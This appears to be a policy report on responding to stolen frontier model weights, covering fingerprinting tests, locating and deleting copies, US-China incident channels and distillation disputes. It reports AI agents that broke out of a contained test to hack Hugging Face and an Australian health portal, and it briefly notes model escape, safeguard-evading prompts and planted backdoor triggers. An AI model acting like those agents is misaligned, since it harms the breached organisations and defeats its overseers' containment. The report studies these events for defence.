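Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report 100 percent on the same benchmark at the same false-alarm rate, using a white-box test. A language model contains a table with a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The test finds the rotation that best lines up two models' tables. If one model derives from the other, the tables line up almost as they are or after a simple reordering, but if the models began training from different random numbers, the best rotation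 looks random. The test then estimates how likely such a close match would be by chance.

This makes the test useful for telling theft from distillation. Two models trained on the same data but started from different random numbers do not count as a match. A new model that a rival trained on the answers of another company's model should not match it either, even if the two sound alike. The distinction matters if the two governments have agreed to help each other with stolen weights but not with distillation, which Lohn says American law may not clearly prohibit.

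Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate causes trouble when investigators screen many models. Suppose they test 1,000 models, five of which derive from the stolen one. A test with SetPrint's error rates would flag about two of those five and about ten unrelated models, so about five out of six flagged models would be false alarms. Such a test can help investigators decide where to look, but a government should not accuse a rival based on its results.

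Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a reliable test either. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models, none derived from another, using a common measure of how similarly two models represent the same text internally. This measure has a known upward bias. Two sets of unrelated random numbers scored 0.976 before correction and 0.001 after it. Even with the correction, every pair of models scored between 0.61 and 0.80, probably because models that train on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. One existing fingerprinting test treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated, so it would not have identified any of these pairs as unrelated.

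### A test with a known false-alarm rate

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach that makes false accusations much easier to control. Language models memorize examples seen late in training slightly better than those seen early. The owner knows the order of its training examples, so it can check whether the suspect model gives higher probability to the later ones. If the owner shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model would show that pattern only by chance.

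The test produces a p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would show a pattern at least as strong by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 modified versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower. An investigator who screens 1,000 models at that threshold should expect almost no false alarms.

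The test needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to each piece of text, but not the model's weights. If a commercial service does not provide these probabilities, the owner can estimate them from a large number of answers. The owner also needs its own training records. It can keep them private by running the test alone, but then a rival has to take its word for the result. To convince the rival, the owner would have to show some of the training examples and their order. This disclosure could be limited, because a random sample is enough and the test still works if the sample becomes public.

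### What the tests need from a rival

Tests for identifying copied models have worked best on small, openly available models, and most of these results come from the researchers who designed the tests. The models most worth stealing are larger, and many also handle images. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that white-box tests designed for text models are much worse at identifying models that handle images. A thief can also make some tests less reliable by modifying the copy.

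Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found in *Who Built This Model?* that three existing white-box tests recognised models built on the same base, which is the usual situation after weights are stolen. The tests struggled to tell whether models of different sizes came from one company's series or were unrelated. The paper's own method did this better, but such a loose resemblance would be poor evidence of theft, since a rival might have hired the company's engineers or copied its training methods without taking the weights.

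The larger difficulty is political, because the accuser needs the suspect's cooperation. The most accurate tests require weights that only the suspect can provide. If the suspect is a company, its government may have to order it to cooperate. If the suspect keeps its model private, investigators can't run a black-box test either, because they have no outputs to examine.

A suspect might agree to a test more readily if it could hand over less of its model. Zhang and Goldstein's test compares one pair of tables at a time, and the word table alone is usually enough unless somebody has tried to disguise the model. If a trillion-parameter model has a vocabulary of 150,000 word fragments and stores 8,000 numbers for each, the table has 1.2 billion numbers, or 0.12 percent of the model, and would be of little use for running it. Handing over the table would be a bit like sending a few grams of uranium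 and keeping the rest. In both cases, investigators would need some assurance that the sample came from the disputed material or model.

The two sides could at least agree on a test beforehand. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that verification methods and shared protocols may be especially suitable for joint research. It also lists risks, including the exposure of sensitive information and sabotage of shared tools by a partner. Fingerprinting seems a good candidate because two laboratories can compare their methods on models whose weights are already public. Each side would then have fewer excuses to reject the other's results in a crisis.

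### Finding the model and cutting it off

A match identifies a model but does not show where all its copies are. A company that runs its own closed model can monitor how customers use it and ban those who misuse it, but it cannot see what someone else does with a copy of the weights. That person can run the model on private hardware and remove its safeguards, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains for openly released models.

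Investigators would have to rely on whoever owns the computers. A cloud company can check which customers rent enough chips to run the stolen model, and perhaps search for the file if its contracts and the law allow. If the computers are abroad, investigators need the government there to order the search. If the copy is in a data centre that belongs to the rival state, only that state can search it.

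Customer records may also point to the wrong people. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes criminal and state-linked groups that break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victims' expense. A Google analyst said one case involved a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. The registered customer is then a victim and might be glad to help, but would first have to learn that the model is there.

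A willing host can easily withdraw the computing power by closing the account or disconnecting the machines. A foreign host may first want a court order, or at least proof that it will accept, and a fingerprint that both sides trust would help most in this case. Before disconnecting anything, the host should save a record of who used the model, because it may lead to other copies.

The thief may soon be running the model somewhere else. Some black-market sellers of access to commercial AI models plan for interruptions by promising a free replacement if the developer blocks the stolen account, according to LB.ua. A large stolen model would take longer to return than a blocked account, because a cluster of advanced chips is much harder to get than a new account.

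Chips that the thief owns are harder to take away. Lohn says that smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips into China, and that the US agency responsible for tracking and recovering them has too little money. A proposed law would collect location information from such chips. He thinks such a measure is probably worthwhile despite its drawbacks, although people could find ways around it. Even perfect location data would not reveal which model the chips are running, and the government whose territory they are in would still have to act.

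### What would prove deletion?

If the search succeeds and the holder agrees to delete the weights, inspectors can watch the holder wipe or destroy a drive, check any backups the holder discloses, and ask for the deletion of models built from the stolen one. These steps can confirm that particular copies are gone, but they cannot rule out others, because a copy on an unplugged drive uses no computing power and sends no signal.

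In practice, "proof" of deletion would be a collection of weaker evidence. Computer records might show that nobody moved the file before the inspectors came. Employees could give sworn statements, which are more credible in a country whose courts punish lying under oath. The owner could keep running fingerprinting tests on new models for several years, and a match would show that the holder had lied or missed a copy. These tests work only if the holder releases a model that outsiders can test.

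These measures work best when the holder has something to lose. A cloud company that never wanted the file would probably delete it. A competitor could face a lawsuit that costs it more than the model is worth. A rival government has much less to fear from these measures and may be tempted to keep a copy.

### The chance of finding every copy

Even a very good search will probably miss at least one copy if there are many. If investigators find each copy independently with probability p, they find all n copies with probability pⁿ. If there are 20 copies and investigators have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, they have about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of finding them all, even though they miss only one on average. To have a 90 percent chance of finding all 20, they would need about a 99.5 percent chance of finding each one.

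In practice, the chances of finding each copy are not independent, which can help the search. A company might keep ten copies in one data centre, where a single inspection would find all of them. If the 20 copies are in two such groups, and each group has a 95 percent chance of discovery, the chance of finding everything rises to 0.95², or about 90 percent. One cooperative insider could also reveal many copies at once.

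But a search can also warn the thief. Suppose the first raid succeeds with 95 percent probability, the other holders hear about it, and the chance of finding each of the remaining 19 copies falls to 80 percent. The chance of finding all 20 is only about 1.4 percent. The countries involved therefore have a strong reason to act at the same hour. Simultaneous raids require agreement on evidence, targets and timing, so rivals could usefully rehearse them.

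The formula still overstates the chance of recovery, because it treats the number of copies as fixed. A thief with one surviving copy can make 19 more in a few days over the one-gigabit line. The investigators also don't know n, so when they find a copy, they cannot tell whether others remain.

### Preparing for what the model can do

The owner can begin preparing defences within hours, without first finding the thief. It can run the original model without safeguards in a secure setting to see what the thief could do with it. If the model is good at finding weaknesses in software, the owner can use it to find the same weaknesses and tell the companies that need to repair them.

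Fixing the weaknesses may be harder than finding them. Lohn reports that AI already finds more flaws than some software maintainers can handle, and that Anthropic had a backlog of thousands. AI can help write patches, but many machines cannot easily shut down for an update, and a faulty patch occasionally crashes them. Attackers can also study a published patch to learn what it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it.

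People who find software flaws typically give the software's maker 90 days before announcing them publicly. A long delay makes sense while few others can find the same flaw. After a theft, the thief has the same tool as the owner, so keeping a flaw quiet protects users much less, which strengthens the case for quick repair. But sending thousands of patches at once would overwhelm the people who have to test them, so the owner would have to start with the flaws that could do the most damage.

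A rival state's hospitals and power stations may run the same software, so they need the warning too. But a list of unrepaired flaws also shows attackers how to break in. The owner could share the list only with the software companies and send the finished patches to everyone, although Lohn's point about patches means the flaws would not stay secret for long. The owner would need different partners for other dangers. If the model can help design a pathogen, for example, the companies that make DNA to order should know what to look for.

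Defenders may also need models whose safeguards don't block defensive work. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models in its investigation, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. It used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News. A government that expects to rely on a particular model after a theft would do well to check beforehand that it can use the model for this work.

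### When partial success is enough

Finding most of the copies helps a good deal if the thief needs a lot of computing power. A 2-terabyte model fits in the memory of ten chips with 200 gigabytes each, and one group could run it with a few more. Serving millions of customers, attacking thousands of targets at once or training a more powerful successor would take far more chips, which are expensive and fairly hard to hide in large numbers. If responders keep the thief out of big data centres, they prevent these larger uses even if several copies survive.

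Delay also helps because a stolen model loses value as newer models are released. Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders. If so, a Chinese company that stole the best American model would gain roughly six months, and a response that kept it from using the model for three months would remove about half of that gain. The estimate is rough, and the gap differs by task. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its open model Kimi K3 trails the top American models but beats some closed ones at certain tasks. Where the gap is smaller, a thief gains less from stealing the model, so delaying its use matters less.

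This calculation fails if the thief uses the model mainly to speed up its own research, as in the scenario Wasil and colleagues describe. An early start could then grow into a longer lead. Denying the thief the first few months of use would matter most, and a response that took half a year to begin would achieve very little.

Ageing also reduces some dangers more than others. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as people repair those flaws, so three months of delay can do lasting good. But a model that can explain how to make a pathogen can do so just as well after newer models appear, so delay helps only if people use the time to build defences, such as better screening of DNA orders or a stock of vaccine.

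The hardest case is a model whose worst use needs little computing power. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon does not need to serve millions of customers, so a dozen rented chips for a week might be enough. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up only 40 gigabytes and could run on a single chip. If there were 20 copies and each had an independent 95 percent chance of being found, at least one would stay in circulation 64 percent of the time. Losing 19 copies and the data centres that ran them would be a disaster for a thief who wanted to build a business, but one remaining copy would be enough for a thief who wanted a single recipe. A government facing that kind of theft should probably put its best people on screening and vaccines from the first day and treat the search for copies as secondary.

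## What arrangements exist for responding together to a stolen model?

No rival governments or competing companies appear to have published a plan for responding together to the theft of a model. The closest is a September 2026 agreement in which the United States and China promised to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not said whether a theft would count. American developers share some information about attempts to copy their models. Under the law on cross-border crime, one country can ask another to seize a stolen file, though the process is slow.

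### The September agreement

Presidents Trump and Xi reached the agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Their officials had discussed AI a few days earlier during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

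Each government then published a short list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its two commitments, as quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), are a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same wording but uses "AI", while the White House uses "super intelligence" and reports that both leaders agreed to that term. The lists also differ on the date of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by" November and China promised "in" November.

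The omissions matter more than these differences. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that the White House had not explained how the U.S.-China channel would work, which agencies would run it or what kinds of incident would call for it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody knew what each side would have to tell the other. Participants in the 2011 Moscow exercise had faced the same uncertainty.

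### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, so it was apparently unfinished seven weeks after the agreement. He does not mention theft in either account.

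Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) noted a day later that the White House had not released its own account of the meeting. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA did not find this in any of the written statements. Officials could not run an emergency procedure based on an oral understanding that only one side has described, even if it is sincere.

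Whether the promised November exchange took place depends partly on what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the leaders' own meeting, where AI did come up. Officials were also preparing a separate session. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On the 24th, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. No public report has confirmed that the session was held.

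There is also no public sign that anyone has used or tested the channel. Testing it would not require an emergency. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, routinely sent each other a test message every hour. Even a working line is useful only if the other side chooses to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

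### Would a stolen model count as an incident?

Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told the news agency AFP before the summit that the real issues are whether the text defines an incident, giving "a stolen model" as his first example, and who sits at each end (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The published texts don't define an incident, and officials and experts have suggested triggers that differ on what would count as one.

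The broadest proposal came from the United States, which called before the September summit for alerts about AI incidents that amount to national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The theft of a leading model would easily count as such an incident.

The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had narrower ideas. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do heavy economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. A theft would not meet this test until somebody used the model, and by then the best chance of finding the copies might have passed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent breaking into websites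 or other online systems in either country. That would cover a model stolen by an AI system, but not one that an employee copied onto a drive and took away.

The Chinese agenda may offer a better opening. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, cites people involved in the negotiations and describes what the Chinese side hoped to settle in November. The Chinese side wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The examples given are a model going out of control and a model escaping, and they do not include theft.

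But responders face much the same problem whether a model has escaped or been stolen, because either way a working copy is on a computer that the developer does not control. At first the developer may not know which has happened. A rule based on where the weights are, rather than how they got there, would cover both cases. It would also let the two governments send the first warning without arguing over who the thief was.

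South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported in May that both countries worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Before the September summit, Bessent said the risks under discussion included cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48. A theft that leaves a criminal group with a model is therefore the kind that the two governments could most easily add to the list.

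### Who would send the warning?

A government can tell another country about a theft only if it knows about it. Triolo argues that each country would first need a domestic system that requires its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for telling the other country. American law is a poor basis for such a system. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore have no duty under the Act to report the theft of its best model if nobody was hurt, though other laws or contracts might require a report.

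Triolo also thinks the channel would need its own technical staff. This seems right for theft, because somebody has to judge whether a fingerprinting result is good enough to justify shutting down a customer's servers. So far the dialogue has run through trade negotiators, who have the authority to agree on a channel but are an odd choice for handling an urgent call about a suspicious file transfer. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that some incidents, such as one affecting nuclear command systems, should reach the two leaders quickly. A workable arrangement would probably have technicians talking directly to each other, with a short list of cases that go straight to the leaders.

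It is doubtful that this could grow much. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. An incident channel fits both views because it doesn't require either country to regulate anything. Triolo expects that the channel could stay useful when relations worsen if the two sides can protect the sensitive information sent through it. A theft notice would be very sensitive because it would reveal that a developer's security had failed and that a copy of its model was available to whoever found it first.

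### Has anyone rehearsed it?

There is no public record of American and Chinese officials rehearsing for a stolen or runaway model. Neither government's list of September results includes an exercise, and the published accounts of Bessent's speech, the Shenzhen meeting and the November agenda don't mention one. No account of an unofficial exercise on stolen weights has been published either, but this is weaker evidence that none took place, because unofficial delegations often meet in private.

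Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security since 2019. Its participants, who include former officials, have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. This could help in a joint search for a stolen model, because two governments that translate "incident" or "loss of control" differently could each think the other had broken an agreement. In October 2026, Brookings also hosted a discussion of practical steps for the official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

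People in unofficial talks can try out a scenario without committing their governments, as Nunn's and Ivanov's teams did in Moscow. The danger is that the work ends with the exercise, as it largely did after 2011. The account 玉渊谭天 spoke to participants in the unofficial American and Chinese talks, among others, and judged cooperation more likely than it had been a few months before. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to the account that his state could act before Washington and build trust. California could improve its reporting rules, but it could not promise China the FBI's help.

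### What researchers have proposed

The idea of rehearsing is older than the channel. The 2023 workshop paper by Shoker and colleagues set out six confidence-building measures for AI:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing of incident reports
- published descriptions of models and their limits
- labels that show where digital content came from
- joint tabletop exercises and joint attempts to find a model's weaknesses
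- sharing of datasets and tests

The September agreement covers the hotline and may lead to some sharing of incident reports. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices comes close to the last item. There are still no joint exercises, although they would be the cheapest way to find out whether the hotline works. The workshop's participants thought either AI companies or governments could carry out these measures, so competing developers could hold a tabletop exercise without waiting for a summit.

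At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together senior researchers from China and the West, called for national safety authorities to agree on incident reporting and contingency plans. The participants did not draft the plans.

Bucknall and colleagues address the objection that any technical cooperation helps the rival. For each kind of work, they ask whether sharing it would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give the partner an opportunity to do harm. Methods of protecting weights do fairly well on this test. Better security does not make a Chinese developer's models more capable, and the United States benefits if criminals find those models harder to steal. A general method for limiting who can copy a file is safe to discuss, but a description of how one company arranges its servers would help an intruder.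 Two AI laboratories could avoid exposing such details by practising on a dummy model in a rented data centre.

### Competing companies

American developers already exchange some warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and in March 2025 its members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to distill their models. This cooperation between commercial rivals against an outside party fits the argument from shared interest well, and it means the companies already know whom to contact.

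Uncertainty over antitrust law has limited how much competing companies share, because exchanging information can raise suspicion that they are coordinating prices or products. Since 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission have said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted such sharing from antitrust law. But the act lapsed in October 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it, which complicates matters for companies that want a lasting arrangement.

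The act's definitions also treat the two kinds of copying differently. The act protects sharing information about threats to the security or confidentiality of a computer system, which plainly include an intruder copying weights from a company's servers. It excludes conduct that merely violates consumer terms of service, and a customer who pays for an account and asks millions of questions to train a rival model may be doing only that. So while the exemption is in force, companies probably have a firmer legal basis for cooperating over stolen weights than over distillation, although so far they have begun cooperating only over distillation.

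A government host can reduce the antitrust worry further by setting the agenda and staying in the room. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran a four-hour tabletop exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, including Microsoft and OpenAI. A second exercise followed in San Francisco that September with about 150 people, and CISA used the results to write a guide to sharing information voluntarily, published in January 2025. CISA did not describe either scenario as a theft of weights, and the participants were Americans and their partners. But the exercises show that commercial competitors will rehearse a security failure together when a government invites them.

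### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers publish and download AI models, had to deal with a real intrusion together. Agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during what was meant to be a contained test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them.

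The victim therefore went public before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and four more days passed before OpenAI recognised its involvement. A channel between the two security teams, with an agreed format for describing an intruder, might have shortened the delay, although OpenAI would still have had to look for a match.

Outsiders joined the investigation afterwards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, published reports on 26 August alongside OpenAI's own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 had joined the attack. That work needed records from both OpenAI and the victim, Hugging Face. Because outsiders examined the agents, Hugging Face did not have to take OpenAI's word,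 and OpenAI did not have to open its records to another company. The same arrangement could suit a theft, where the owner of the weights and the company hosting the suspect copy may each have secrets to keep. The process was not quick, though, as the reports came out 44 days after the attack ended.

It was also an easy case politically. OpenAI had no wish to defend the intruders, and both companies were under American law. OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government health portal, VOA notes, but Australia is an American ally. Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted by The Straits Times, how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. They would face the same question after a theft, with the added difficulty that the stolen model had not been recovered.

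### Export controls

Among American laws, export controls have dealt most directly with model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

Even a restored rule would do little to help recover a stolen model. A licence requirement binds a company deciding whether to export a file, but a thief has already ignored stricter laws. The rule would give prosecutors another charge, but it would not oblige a foreign government to search a data centre. It could also hinder recovery, because an American company might need a licence to send part of a model to a Chinese laboratory for comparison.

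Controls on computing power may help more. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times. The rule covers hardware rather than weights, but limiting who may rent powerful chips could make it harder for some foreign thieves to run a large stolen model. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The measure therefore also hinders any joint response, since it makes China less inclined to give help the victim might need.

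### Asking another government to seize the file

If the copy is on a server abroad, the victim's government would normally use mutual legal assistance, a procedure in which one state asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case. The United States and China have had an agreement on this since 2001, which covers searches, the seizure of evidence and help with confiscating the proceeds of crime. Such assistance usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. A theft of weights should meet that condition, since both countries punish computer break-ins and the theft of trade secrets, but distillation might not.

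Under the agreement, either side may decline a request that would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, and a powerful AI model bears on all of these. The victim cannot easily bypass the government, either. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give foreign courts or police any data stored in China without official approval, so a Chinese cloud company that wanted to help American investigators would need the Chinese government's permission first.

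Speed is also a problem, because a thief can copy a large model in hours. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a foreign request.

Cybercrime treaties are meant to shorten the wait for help from another country. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to keep a contact point open around the clock, and lets one member ask another to preserve data quickly before a formal request arrives. The United States is a member, but China and Russia are not. A newer United Nations convention with similar provisions opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, where China signed it and the United States did not. It takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it, and it can't bind the United States unless the United States ratifies it. The United States and China, which have the most valuable models,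 therefore still have no cybercrime treaty in force between them.

These treaties also don't quite provide for deletion. Under the Budapest Convention, police who seize data must be able to copy it and then remove it from the suspect's computer or make it inaccessible there. The convention's official explanatory report adds that "removal" does not mean destruction, because a court may later order the data returned. This makes sense for a suspect's accounts or photographs, but with stolen weights it means that police in the helping country would lawfully hold a working copy of the model for as long as the case lasted. A request would need an extra agreement on who keeps that copy, whether anyone may run it and when it must be destroyed.

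Courts can order deletion within their own territory. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed a Chinese-linked spying program from about 4,200 American computers, under court warrants and with a technique that French police and a French company had developed. France and the United States each removed the program from computers on their own soil. But the two countries are allies, and the owners of the infected computers were victims who had no reason to want the program back.

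American and Chinese police can work together when both governments want results. According to the list of September outcomes that Xinhua published, their drug and law enforcement agencies jointly solved several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and caught dozens of suspects in the two countries. That claim comes from a government with an interest in showing progress, and seized drugs, unlike stolen model weights, are not something the police's own state would like to use. Still, officers who have already exchanged evidence and coordinated arrests would be a more promising starting point than a trade delegation.

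## What if the rival is the thief, or keeps what it finds?

The rival may be the one that stole the model, or it may help catch the criminals who did and quietly keep a copy. The United States spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, and China denied it each time. The dispute gives some idea of how the two governments would argue if one suspected the other of stealing weights, but it was about distillation and does not show that China has stolen any.

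### The American accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting the abilities of its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Asia Times. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. Kyle Chan of Brookings compared finding such traffic to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (O'Brien 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

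The White House made the same accusation on 23 April in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill the leading American models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and prompts that got around the models' safeguards. He promised to share intelligence with American companies and to look for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable.

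In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him calling legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemning covert, large-scale distillation.

The most detailed accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published on 8 September. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or word fragments) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

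That phrase is cautious. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that it alleges awareness but not direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further and describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged". The difference would matter in a joint search, because a government that only knew what its companies were doing might still agree to stop them, while one that had encouraged them would be investigating its own policy.

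### China's replies

China's first direct answer to the Moonshot charge was its Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), dated 27 July. The ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and had no legal backing. It argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them. This argument has some force against the claim that Moonshot copied a whole model, but a developer could still use a rival model's answers late in training.

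The ministry also countered that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It repeated this accusation on 9 September in reply to the advisory, and said that the companies had disclosed the practice in their own research reports. It named no company either time. O'Brien gives the example of the American coding tool Cursor, whose maker acknowledged building a product on an open model from Moonshot. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, so the example is poor support for a charge of double standards.

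The September reply went further in defending distillation itself. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry called it a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and complained that American companies' user agreements contain unfair geographic restrictions. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but said it was ready to discuss AI risks through the planned dialogue.

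The two governments therefore disagree about both what happened and whether it would be wrong, and better evidence could settle only the first disagreement. They should find it easier to agree that stealing weights is wrong, since both countries already punish computer break-ins, and China's defence of distillation as normal business would not cover copying files from a company's servers.

### Is China stealing weights?

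Kratsios wrote that models built by covert distillation do not match the full performance of the original. A thief with the weights would have that full performance. Distillation also leaves no stolen file to recover, though the victim can block accounts and seek penalties.

The public evidence about theft is thinner. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. In September 2026, Google researchers reported that Chinese hackers were targeting private AI research and models at AI companies and elsewhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. The reported targeting does not show that the hackers obtained any models.

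The hackers may well be able to steal the weights. On 4 December the Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (2026) reported that security reviews had found the companies poorly protected against sophisticated attempts to steal weights. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) carried Anthropic's reply that the reviews came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had no access to Anthropic's systems.

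Lohn told a congressional advisory commission in April that China's motive to steal American AI was growing. He cited the advantage in hacking, the secrecy around Mythos, and developers' lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. A thief who got into a developer's network might take the list along with the model. Stolen technology could also strengthen Chinese industry and weaken American companies in world markets.

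Lohn thought the incentives were still mixed. China blocks American AI services, and when he testified it had bought none of the AI chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Its fear of hidden triggers in foreign models also has some basis, since researchers have planted them with as few as 250 documents. Lohn was arguing about motive and did not identify a theft. Later events fit his argument that the motive is growing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. An analyst they quote thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. A government that guards such tools probably also wants to know what its rival's can do.

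### When the rival is the suspect

If the victim has good reason to suspect the rival government, asking it to join the search would probably be a mistake. The request would reveal to the rival what the victim had noticed and give it time to move the copies. The victim would do better to work on defences and gather evidence with allies, and then decide whether to confront the rival.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues for making distillation cost Chinese companies more than it earns them. A bill in Congress would publish a list of the companies responsible and let the president impose sanctions without requiring him to. The article argues that this discretion is useful because the president can offer to withhold sanctions if the companies stop and make commitments the United States can verify.

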